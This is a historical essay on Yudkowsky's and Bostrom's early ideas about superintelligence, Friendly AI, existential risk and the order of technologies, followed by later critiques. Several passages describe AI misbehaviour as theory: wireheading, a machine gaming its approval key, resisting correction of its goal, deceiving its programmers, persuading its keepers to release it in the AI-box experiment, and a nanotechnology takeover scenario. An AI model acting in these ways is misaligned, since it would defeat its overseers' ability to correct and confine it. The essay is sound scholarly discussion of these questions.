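The danger came from Drexler's nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected to lead to "a planetwide and very short war". Sooner or later, he argued in the *Principles*, somebody will create "either a superweapon or a superintelligence", and people can choose only which comes first. Intelligence can at least have a conscience, so humanity's best chance of survival was to build it as fast as possible. That is very nearly the sentence with which Good opened his 1965 paper, but with the reason that Good left out. (Bostrom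 soon made the choice of which technology comes first into a general principle.)

The *Plan* counted the singularity as achieved when at least one mind greater than human had "enough power to prevent catastrophe". Failure meant any event that sterilised the earth, and billions of deaths would be a partial failure. The means was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using its improved intelligence each time. Yudkowsky thought the best existing example was Lenat's Eurisko, the program that had won naval war games. He told the list that the target was 2010, and the *Plan* gave 2005 as the preferred date. Both were deadlines for beating nanotechnology, not forecasts of when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky's version of the rescue claim is the first since Drexler's to tie the machine to a particular disaster, and the first to set a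 year as the deadline.

Yudkowsky thought a small group could not write a mind alone, so he proposed to publish the core of the program free, as the makers of the Linux operating system had done, and let volunteers improve it. He expected companies to join in because the program could help their programmers find mistakes. People have a visual cortex for seeing but no "codic cortex" for reading code, he wrote, and a human programmer is like a blind painter. Computing accounted for half of American companies' capital spending, so even a modest saving would be worth a great deal to them. In seeking profit, they would pay for most of the work of building a machine to save the world. A non-profit institute would do the rest and finally run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers.

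Yudkowsky's political plan was less attractive. He hoped that politicians would not interfere and that supercomputer vendors would believe in the project or "turn a blind eye". If Congress passed a law that hindered the project too much, it could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. People who disagreed would eventually find out, but by then the machine might be deciding what to do next.

He opposed slowing nanotechnology, even though he expected it to cause a war. He argued in the *Principles* that a ban in the democracies would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would prepare the public to accept laws against all of them. He also thought nanotechnology might be necessary for making the computers that AI needed. Some enthusiasts feared AI and trusted nanotechnology, and he warned that if each side tried to suppress the technology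 the other favoured, both would lose. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out the tyres. He traced the movement's ancestry through anarcho-capitalism and libertarian science fiction. He said this "isn't an argument", but it helps to explain why he found these arguments so convincing. He accepted limits on the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as with nuclear weapons.

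For Yudkowsky, as for Kurzweil's readers, delay also meant that more people would die. He wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way.

In 1948 Dubarle had worried about who would own a governing machine. Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to expect the first group that built a superintelligence to rule everyone else. He expected the machine's power to so far exceed the differences between people that it would affect them all in exactly the same way, as a tidal wave does when it crosses a pond. His argument assumed that nobody would give the machine orders, because a machine that obeyed its makers would treat them very differently from their neighbours.

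Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of any usual fate for intelligent species that was consistent with the lack of any sign of aliens. If such species usually build superintelligences that spread through space, one of those machines should have reached the earth by now, and if they usually survive without building them, the species themselves should have arrived.

The whole plan depends on the belief that an intelligent machine will develop a conscience, so its builders can hurry without skipping any necessary safety work. If that belief is wrong, rushing to finish before nanotechnology arrives leaves them less time to make the machine good.

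### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. In a note added to the *Plan*, he explained that he had come to think a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed. The institute still aimed to create the AI, but a private research team would now design it, with the open-source industry as a fallback.

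He then worked for about eight months on what the machine's goals should be. In 2001 the Singularity Institute announced the result, which became *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In the abstract he asks whether a mind equal to or greater than a human one will be benevolent or malevolent, helpful or hostile, "safe or uncaring". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which Kurzweil's website republished, contrasts a Friendly AI, whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity, with the hostile machines of Hollywood films, and then turns from human beings to "minds in general". "Uncaring" was the important word, because hating and loving are things that human minds do. A machine need not hate people, as in the films, or come to love them, as Yudkowsky had hoped.

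Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles* he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but whether it implied kindness was now "unknown". If there turned out to be no objective morality, then endless growth for every human being was "definitely the meaning that I'd currently choose". His 1996 bet had left out the possibility that he would have to choose a goal himself, and so could lose something he valued.

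*Creating Friendly AI* is mainly about how a machine should hold its goals and much less about what those goals should be, as the Alignment Forum's summary points out. An ordinary program takes whatever its programmers typed as its final goal, including any mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be uncertain about its final goal, or "supergoal", and to treat what its programmers say as evidence about what that goal is.

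Suppose that such a machine is asked to raise £200 for the family in "The Monkey's Paw" and thinks of a plan. It believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan is what the family wants, which would be worth 10 points, and a 10 per cent chance that they would think it a catastrophe, which would cost 1,000. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91.

Asking first loses a point, but the machine drops the plan if the family objects, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points. The machine therefore asks, and an honest answer serves its goal. Good had made docility a condition without explaining where it would come from. Here docility follows from the machine's goal, so the machine has no reason to resist it.

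Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to consider how it came to have its goals. If a tired programmer leaves out the word "not", the machine should be able to trace the faulty instruction to that slip and correct it, because the programmers would not stand by the process that produced it. It could correct for their prejudices by the same reasoning. One of his aims was "programmer-independence", meaning that two competent teams with different politics should end up with machines that agree.

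Other parts of the design deal with specific faults. In "wireheading", a machine learns to reward itself instead of doing its job, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain. Lenat had seen a small example in Eurisko, where one rule earned a high score by adding its name to the list of rules that had discovered other useful rules. A "subgoal stomp" occurs when a subgoal displaces the goal it was meant to serve, as when a machine built to cure cancer protects its laboratory at the expense of the patients.

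"Ethical injunctions" are rules that the machine keeps even when its own calculations favour breaking them, such as a rule against deceiving its programmers. A rational machine has a reason to accept such a rule. Suppose that out of 100,000 cases, deceiving the programmers would truly be best in 1, and faulty reasoning would make it look best in another 100. The machine would then be right about 1 per cent of the time when it concluded that it ought to lie, and if it knew this, it should distrust the conclusion.

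These ideas answer much of Wiener's worry about machines that could not be told everything people want. But the builders still have to specify what the programmers' statements are evidence of. If the machine treats them as evidence about what will make a programmer press the approval key, it will learn to get the key pressed. It also has less reason to ask as it grows more certain, so one certain of the wrong answer would resist correction as much as any other machine. Nobody could test the design in 2001, because no program could use it.

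### What the machine should want

Yudkowsky returned to the goals themselves in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wrote that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He later added that the insight had taken two days.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) starts from the idea that people can ask for something other than what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The superintelligence would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

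Good had suggested in 1982 that people might build the machine and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics. Yudkowsky's machine would instead have to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. That is at least a factual question, though an extremely hard one. The proposal also partly addresses Minsky's worry that human goals are ambiguous, since the machine does not have to act on every wish. It is less clear that the people alive today would welcome the result. With more knowledge and thought, they might arrive at wishes that would horrify them now, and they would have to trust the machine that these wishes were really their own.

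### The mistake, seen from 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his younger self. In one, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he asked why "Eliezer2001" had not stopped everything once he noticed the problem of Friendly AI. He suspected that he had been reluctant to lose momentum and had hated the thought of being unable to say "I'm ready to start coding". Above all, he wrote, he had not realised "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". He compared himself to teenagers who know they could die but still do not wear seat belts.

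This seems at odds with his message of 1998, in which he calmly accepted that the whole human race might die, but he had accepted those deaths for the sake of something greater. He does not seem to have taken seriously that everyone might die because of a programmer's mistake, with nothing of value to follow. His diagnosis is plausible, but people tend to find interesting causes for their own old mistakes, and he had also simply believed an argument that was wrong.

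### Danger and remedy

Yudkowsky set out his mature view in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He returns there to the spare atoms he wrote about in 1996, but no longer says that he does not care. He writes that an AI could neither hate nor love people and still have another use for the atoms they are made of.

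Yudkowsky credits Good with the idea of the intelligence explosion and explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average. Over 10,000 generations, that multiplies the reaction about 400 times, while a figure of 0.9994 would have shrunk it to a 400th of its original strength. In the same way, a program will stop improving if each improvement leads to slightly less than one more, and will improve faster and faster if each leads to slightly more than one. Good's paragraph gave no rate of improvement. The comparison supplies a possible one, but nobody knew what the figure for an AI would be. It also suggests that people may get little warning, because the two programs would look almost the same beforehand.

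Nanotechnology also has a new role in the chapter. In 2000 it was the danger, and AI had to be built before it arrived. Now Yudkowsky imagines a fast AI that solves protein folding, orders suitable molecules from commercial laboratories by email, and uses them to build its own nanotechnology. He guesses that this might take about a week, which is some 19,000 years of thinking for a mind running a million times faster than a human one. He admits that he made up the scenario, and says that a cleverer mind would probably find a better way. If he is right, the machine does not need to be given weapons, so its owners gain little by keeping weapons away from it.

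Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways builders can fail. They may give the machine the aim they intended when that aim was bad, or they may fail to give it the aim they intended. He illustrates the second with a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well, but somebody then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story suggests a problem with Good's plan to teach a machine ethics from examples of good conduct.

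Yudkowsky still favors building a good superintelligence before anyone builds a dangerous one. He distinguishes strategies that need everybody's cooperation, strategies that need most people's, and "local" strategies that one group can carry out alone. A permanent ban on AI would need everybody's cooperation, but Friendly AI would need only one successful project, because that AI could then protect people from other dangers, including less careful projects.

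In 2000 the institute had aimed to start an intelligence explosion, but by the time of Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it aimed "to reduce the risk of a catastrophe" from one. The paper begins with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and cites Vinge and Kurzweil for the word "singularity". It also presents AI as a possible remedy for disease and the risk of nuclear war.

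The local strategy brings back, among programmers, the race that Cade had described between governments. If a careless team needs ten years to build a superintelligence and a careful one needs fifteen, the careful team has to start more than five years earlier to finish first. Anything that makes AI easier to build shortens the careless team's work, but does not necessarily shorten the work of making the machine Friendly. In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted everyone to hurry and had hoped that a whole industry would help.

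## Bostrom's existential risk and the order of technologies, 1998–2003

Yudkowsky argued in 2000 that people could not choose whether to have dangerous technologies, only which came first. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who taught at Yale and then moved to Oxford, turned this idea into a general principle. He moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky. In 1999 he and others wrote *The Transhumanist FAQ* for a movement that, like the Extropians, hoped to use technology to take people beyond their present limits. Finney and Hanson, who had debated the singularity with Vinge, commented on his first paper about superintelligence. By 2003 his position was close to Good's opening sentence of 1965, and he had given reasons for it that a reader could check.

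### A forecast built on Moravec's arithmetic

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used "superintelligence" in the broad sense that is now usual, for any intellect far beyond the best human minds. It could be a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects, pointing out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

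He set out the case for expecting superhuman machines in the first third of the twenty-first century, and began with the computing power of the brain. His upper estimate was

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He suspected that the true figure was much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be heard above the brain's general noise.

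Bostrom relied on Moravec for a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of *Robot*, compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion. A program needs about 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's job, and the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of volume and got a tenth as much. Penrose had objected to any extrapolation from the retina. Bostrom thought that if the retina differed from the rest of the brain, it was probably more efficient, because evolution has had longer to perfect such a basic task.

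The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. Reaching Moravec's figure would take about six doublings, and reaching the upper figure about 17. Computing power was doubling every 12 to 18 months, so Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Unlike Kurzweil, he trusted the trend for only about 15 more years. After that, he wrote, forecasters would have to work out directly what was physically possible.

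Software was harder to forecast. Bostrom expected engineers to copy the brain's learning rules and let a machine learn as a child does, and he offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about 15 years. He argued that a few learning rules and a rough starting structure might be enough if the cortex starts out as fairly general-purpose material, as two findings suggested. When researchers rerouted newborn ferrets' visual signals to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille.

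But dolphins and whales have much bigger cortices than people and no abstract language. Bostrom replied that the difference might be something simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. It may well be simple, but nobody knew what it was, and finding it could take a long time.

Bostrom expected that once machines reached human level, they would help build better ones. He described this feedback loop, which is Good's intelligence explosion, without attributing it to anyone. He added that machines could copy skills from one another without repeating the training, and that a mind of human quality would become what he called weakly superintelligent just by running on faster hardware.

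In 1998 Bostrom did not claim that anyone needed a superintelligent machine to survive. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that the machine would be obedient, or even harmless, and predicted that people would probably build it either way. Each step would be profitable, and some people would not mind if machines gradually displaced biological humans, a view Moravec held.

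Bostrom later added postscripts comparing the paper with events. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second, well above Moravec's figure for the brain, and Bostrom knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. This does not refute him, because he had allowed for a delay of up to ten years before AI researchers got such machines, but it does show that knowing when the hardware will be ready is little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive. In March 2008 he wrote that he would give superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. He explained that he had outlined the case for an early date and had not meant to deny that there was a case against it.

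### Disasters without a second chance

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the careful account of the danger that the rescue claim had lacked since 1965. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from a car theft, a country from a recession, and the whole world probably from a thinner ozone layer, but the victims of a fatal car crash or a genocide cannot recover. An existential risk threatens the whole world with something it could not recover from. In his definition, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

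Bostrom argued that people have learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them repeatedly, but that nobody can learn from an existential disaster this way. He also complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk.

For Bostrom, whether something is a risk depends on what people know. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but he counted it as an existential risk at the time because they could not be sure. By the same reasoning, Drexler's assemblers were a risk in 2002 to anyone who could not yet tell whether they could work, even if Smalley was right that they can't.

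He divided existential disasters into four groups, with names suggested partly by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** people survive but never become "posthuman", his word for a society of greatly enhanced and long-lived beings.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman society comes about, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
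- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

The second group is the most debatable. A hundred million years of healthy, contented village life would count as an existential disaster, because humanity would have missed most of its potential. Bostrom himself concluded that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential disaster is nil. This makes it true by definition that humanity needs advanced technology to be saved, and someone who would be happy with village life has no reason to accept that claim. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objected from the opposite side that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and ignores the opportunities in radical change. The critic also thought a disaster that kills many people, but not everyone, was much more likely than annihilation. Bostrom did not deny that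 such disasters matter, but he called even the world wars "mere ripples" in their effect on the fate of the species.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and did not show how he had reached it. Part of his argument was that humanity's long record of survival is less reassuring than it looks. Even if natural disasters wiped out life on most planets like ours, anyone looking back on a long history would be on one of the planets that escaped.

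Bostrom ranked the possible bangs roughly by probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Asteroids and comets, which had figured in Moravec's case for building machines quickly, came tenth out of eleven.

### Danger and remedy in one machine

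Bostrom's example of bad programming was a machine told to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. This is Yudkowsky's "subgoal stomp", with computing power as the subgoal. Bostrom thought an ordinary war between people and robots of about human ability, a favourite of the mass media, was extremely unlikely.

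Superintelligence appears again among Bostrom's "shrieks". A small group might control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and permanently impose the group's values on the world, even with the machine working perfectly. In 1948, Dubarle had feared something similar from a state with a governing machine.

Yet Bostrom also thought a superintelligence might prevent one of the whimpers. Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them could be very fast. Suppose some of them spend a tenth of their resources on music and friendship, while others spend everything on making copies. The copiers will spread faster, and after enough generations there may be hardly any music or friendship left. The winners might not even be conscious. This is a serious problem for Moravec, who expected machine culture to last forever by growing. One remedy is to tax the minds that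 spend everything on copying, but a tax works only if nobody can escape it. Bostrom concluded that the world might need a single agent at the highest level, which he called a "singleton". He suggested that a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence could fill the role. In 1962, Good had half-seriously proposed having one machine for the whole world, to prevent quarrels between two.

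### Speeding some technologies and slowing others

Bostrom, like Vinge and Drexler, doubted that governments could stop a profitable technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little smuggling does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. He thought people could still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the others. The term is his, but the concept is older, as Nielsen (2024) notes.

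Suppose an engineered plague will be possible in ten years and a vaccine against it in fifteen, leaving people defenceless for five years. If more funding brings the vaccine forward to year 12, and stricter laboratory controls delay the plague to year 13, people will never be defenceless, even though both are still invented and nothing is banned.

In practice the two kinds of research can be hard to separate. Bostrom described how Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They had found a method that could be used to make a weapon, and they published it.

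Bostrom named superintelligence as one of the technologies especially worth promoting. It could advise people on policy. It would also speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence. Drexler had wanted his automated engineers to shorten the same period. Bostrom admitted that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but he called them "dangers that we will have to face at some point no matter what". He allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thinks it important to reach superintelligence by uploading people may want nanotechnology first.

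Bostrom treated nanotechnology and superintelligence unevenly. He thought others might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate assemblers, even before it had attacked anybody, because developing them without regulation would endanger the world more than firing a few nuclear missiles in random directions. One careless superintelligence project could also kill everyone, but he proposed no such measures against it. He presumably thought force could only delay a technology. Delaying assemblers would give engineers time to finish a defence, but delaying superintelligence would help only if researchers used the time to learn how to give a machine the right goals, and in 2002 very few people were trying to.

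### What the first superintelligence should want

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that superintelligence may be "the last invention humans ever need to make". This is nearly Good's phrase, but neither this paper nor *Existential Risks* includes Good in its references. Bostrom may have met the phrase in Vinge's paper, which he cites and which quotes Good's paragraph.

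| Writer | Cited in *Existential Risks* for | Cited in *Ethical Issues* for |
|---|---|---|
| Good | not cited | not cited |
| Moravec | future computing power; superintelligence | the chance of superintelligence within decades |
| Drexler | destructive replicators and the defence against them | molecular manufacturing |
| Vinge | superintelligence | its sudden arrival |
| Kurzweil | superintelligence; uploading | the chance of superintelligence within decades |
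| Yudkowsky | badly chosen goals | friendliness; the failure of confinement |

Bostrom used Moravec and Kurzweil mainly as authorities on what machines would be able to do and when. He left out Moravec's argument that a growing culture could survive for ever and Moravec's view that people should be glad to be replaced. He turned to Yudkowsky on control.

Good had required the machine to be docile. Bostrom thought this was possible, because resentment of slavery comes from human motives, which a machine need not have. A superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to be free. Moravec gave the same answer to Wiener's example of the clever Greek slave. But a superintelligence could just as easily have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would then turn the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and would resist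 any attempt to change that goal.

Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence could be kept confined. Even if it could communicate only by text, it might persuade its keepers to let it out. As preliminary evidence, he cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky played the machine in typed conversations and persuaded the people playing its keepers to release him. A game with a few volunteers shows little about how trained guards would behave, though a superintelligence would also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

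The outcome depends on the goal the machine starts with, and Bostrom thought that goal should be friendliness, at least towards all human beings and probably towards many animals. The benefits might be so vast that even a tiny share would give someone a very long and good life, so he thought including everyone mattered more than dividing the benefits exactly.

A friendly machine would then stay friendly. A man who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, because he can foresee that they would suffer. In the same way, a machine judges every option, including changing its goals, by the goals it has now. Human motives are muddled and shifting, so the argument applies to people only loosely. Bostrom wanted builders to give the machine one explicit top goal, so that the argument would apply to it fully.

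But by the same argument, a machine would keep a bad goal as well as a good one, since the paperclip maker also judges every option by its present goal. An explicit and permanent aim is therefore the best design if the builders have chosen the aim correctly and the worst if they have made a mistake. Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which the machine was uncertain about its goal, left more room for builders' mistakes.

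Bostrom's partial answer was that people who did not know how to judge an outcome could ask the machine to estimate how they would judge it after thinking for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. This resembles the proposal Yudkowsky published the following year. The machine could also help its owners work out what they really meant by a request, help that the father in "The Monkey's Paw" did not have. But it would do either only if its original goal led it to help them, and Bostrom stressed that its builders still had to choose that goal carefully.

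### One danger or two

Bostrom doubted that there was any problem a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve. Clarke had said much the same in *Playboy*, but Bostrom also argued that the machine should come early. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. If it arrives before advanced nanotechnology and turns out well, it can protect them from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both.

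He gave no numbers, but the argument is easy to put into them. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if people face it without a superintelligence, and *s* the chance that superintelligence does. The chance of survival is then

superintelligence first: 1 − *s*

nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*)

With *n* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, people have a 0.80 chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first and a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance if it comes second. Having superintelligence first is always better as long as *s* is the same in both cases. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed as a rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, which here favours developing superintelligence first.

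However, *s* need not be the same, since people who wait have more time to learn how to build the machine safely. Suppose waiting until after nanotechnology lowers the risk from superintelligence to *s′*. The chance of survival is then 0.9 × (1 − *s′*), which exceeds 0.80 if *s′* is below about 0.11. Waiting therefore gives a better chance of survival if it cuts the risk from superintelligence roughly in half.

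Waiting cannot improve the chance of survival if nanotechnology is the greater danger. If the risk from nanotechnology, *n*, is 0.25 and the risk from superintelligence, *s*, is 0.2, people would have a 0.75 chance of survival even if researchers used the delay to make superintelligence perfectly safe, against 0.80 for going ahead. The argument therefore depends largely on which technology is more dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom had ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs and bad programming fourth, so it is not surprising that he favoured speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he later judged the risks of staying in the present situation to be low compared with the risk of the step to AI. On that view, the same formula supports waiting.

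The argument also assumes that people cannot put off building superintelligence forever. If they could, they would face only the risk from nanotechnology and have a 0.90 chance of surviving, the highest figure so far. Bostrom thought putting it off forever was unrealistic, for the reasons he had given in 1998.

Bostrom concluded that people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Care and speed conflict, and the argument about order supports only taking care and meeting a deadline. Suppose nanotechnology is 20 years away, the risk of extinction from superintelligence, *s*, is 0.2 today, and safety research lowers it by half a percentage point a year. Superintelligence built in year 19 would still come before nanotechnology, and *s* would have fallen to about 0.105. Even if other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each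 year until then, the chance of survival is 0.88, compared with 0.80 for building today.

A better reason for haste is that people will die while they wait, which was also the reason Kurzweil's readers had. Bostrom noted in *Existential Risks* that if the survival of people now alive is a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable, a long delay is itself an existential disaster. He did not commit himself to that premise, but he returned to it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asked what would be best for existing people and found that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the position abhorrent in present circumstances.

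The most important assumption is that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely, which is why *n* does not appear in the formula for superintelligence first. If the machine removes only half of the danger, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If it removes none, the chance is 0.72 whichever technology comes first. If the machine's designs leak to terrorists and double the danger, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and it would have been safer to get nanotechnology first. Bostrom expected superintelligence to speed up nanotechnology in general, which would help people building weapons as well as those building defences.

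To remove the danger completely, the machine would need to put defences everywhere or watch every laboratory in the world, including those of governments that objected. Its builders could not stop a machine that powerful, so any mistake in its goal would be permanent. A machine that only gave advice would be safer, but people might ignore the advice, leaving more of the danger from nanotechnology in place. If an adviser carried a risk of only 0.05 and removed half the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, better than the 0.80 that the more powerful machine offers. Bostrom could reply that somebody would soon build the more powerful kind anyway, in which case the adviser would have to be good enough to help people prepare for it.

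## How the lineage has been read since 2008, and how its forecasts stand

While Bostrom and Yudkowsky were building on the older writers, scholars outside the movement began to study those writers too. Some read the hope for superintelligent machines as a religion, others as a kind of liberal politics or an ideology that serves the companies now building the machines. People inside the movement also wrote its history, mostly to trace where its arguments came from.

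### A heaven made of software

Midgley and Noble compared technological hopes with religion in the 1990s. Robert Geraci, who taught religious studies at Manhattan College, worked out the comparison in detail for Moravec and Kurzweil. In *Apocalyptic AI*, an article he later expanded into a book, Geraci (2008) found three features in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in there.

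He found a counterpart for each in the robotics books. In the Book of Revelation, God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, while in Moravec and Kurzweil, evolution is about to defeat the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. The new world is cyberspace, and the new body is virtual. The books also have a form of resurrection, since both men thought that powerful enough computers could simulate the dead.

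Geraci's best evidence that this is more than a loose analogy is his comparison of America with Japan in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Shinto, Japan's native religion, finds sacred power in trees and rocks as well as manufactured things. When factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate the emperor's accession. Geraci thinks this is partly why the Japanese have welcomed robots into public life without needing them to offer salvation. If Moravec's forecasts had come from engineering alone, Japanese engineers might have made them too. But only a handful of American and British authors did, and they read one another's books, which could also explain the difference.

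This reading does little to settle whether the forecasts are true. Geraci wrote in 2010 that they matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect what people fund and expect. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he went further and argued that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, so nobody has much reason to believe the latest. He allowed that Moravec and Kurzweil point to real technical achievements. The bad record of prophets counts against Kurzweil only as far as his forecasts resemble theirs. His chess forecast, which was right to within a year, looks more like an engineer's.

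The apocalyptic reading also fits some of the writers better than others. In an apocalypse such as the Book of Revelation, God has settled the ending in advance, but Good thought the outcome depended on whether the machine was docile, and Yudkowsky came to think that a programmer's mistake could kill everyone.

### From expansion to threat

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, reads the same people as political thinkers. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers transhumanist visions ranging from utopia to warnings of catastrophe. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), which borrows the title of Yudkowsky's first essay, sorts these futures by what is supposed to bring them about. In the "Promethean" future, free individuals remake themselves. In the "spontaneous" one, markets put scattered knowledge to use,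 and in the "scalar" one, somebody adds up everyone's interests over the very long term.

The change is easiest to see between the Extropians and Bostrom. According to *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024), most Extropians wanted private companies to take over even defence and the police. One of them, Tom W. Bell, planned a community in international waters, "the last free place on Earth". In 1998 Bostrom helped found a rival association open to other politics. He doubted that markets would pay for protection against existential risks, since it earns little today, and he wanted governments to coordinate. Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" on the website of the IEET, an institute Bostrom co-founded.

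The change is real, but fear did not simply replace hope. Drexler was afraid of nanotechnology in 1986, and Bostrom still wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible" in 2003. Both saw the threat as a reason to build the machine. In a working paper on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation, Gleiberman argues that this combination is a strategy, and that the movement turned transhumanist optimism into talk of safety while still promoting the same technologies. The combination is there, but a strategy is harder to prove, since Good had already put the hope and the warning into one paper in 1965, when there was no movement to promote.

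Bell and Taillandier also trace the hope back to British socialists of the 1920s, decades before Good. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued that humanity's survival depended on applying scientific reason to society. Good's opening sentence is similar, but has the machine in place of scientists. In a 1929 book, Bernal imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years on dancing, poetry and lovemaking before surgeons fitted them with mechanical organs. Arthur C. Clarke later called the book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made".

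### One ideology or several

Haldane also wanted eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put this link at the centre of their 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as explaining why AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most things people can. Gebru and Torres argue that this aim has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the companies talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for the harm their systems do. They want researchers to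 build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can test those.

The early writers give this some support. In 1962 Good's second plan, in case machines reached a limit, was "specially bred men and women", and Clarke joked about euthanasia for people with an IQ below 150. But an idea's origins don't show what effects it has now. A company where nobody has heard of Haldane can still build a hiring program that discriminates against women.

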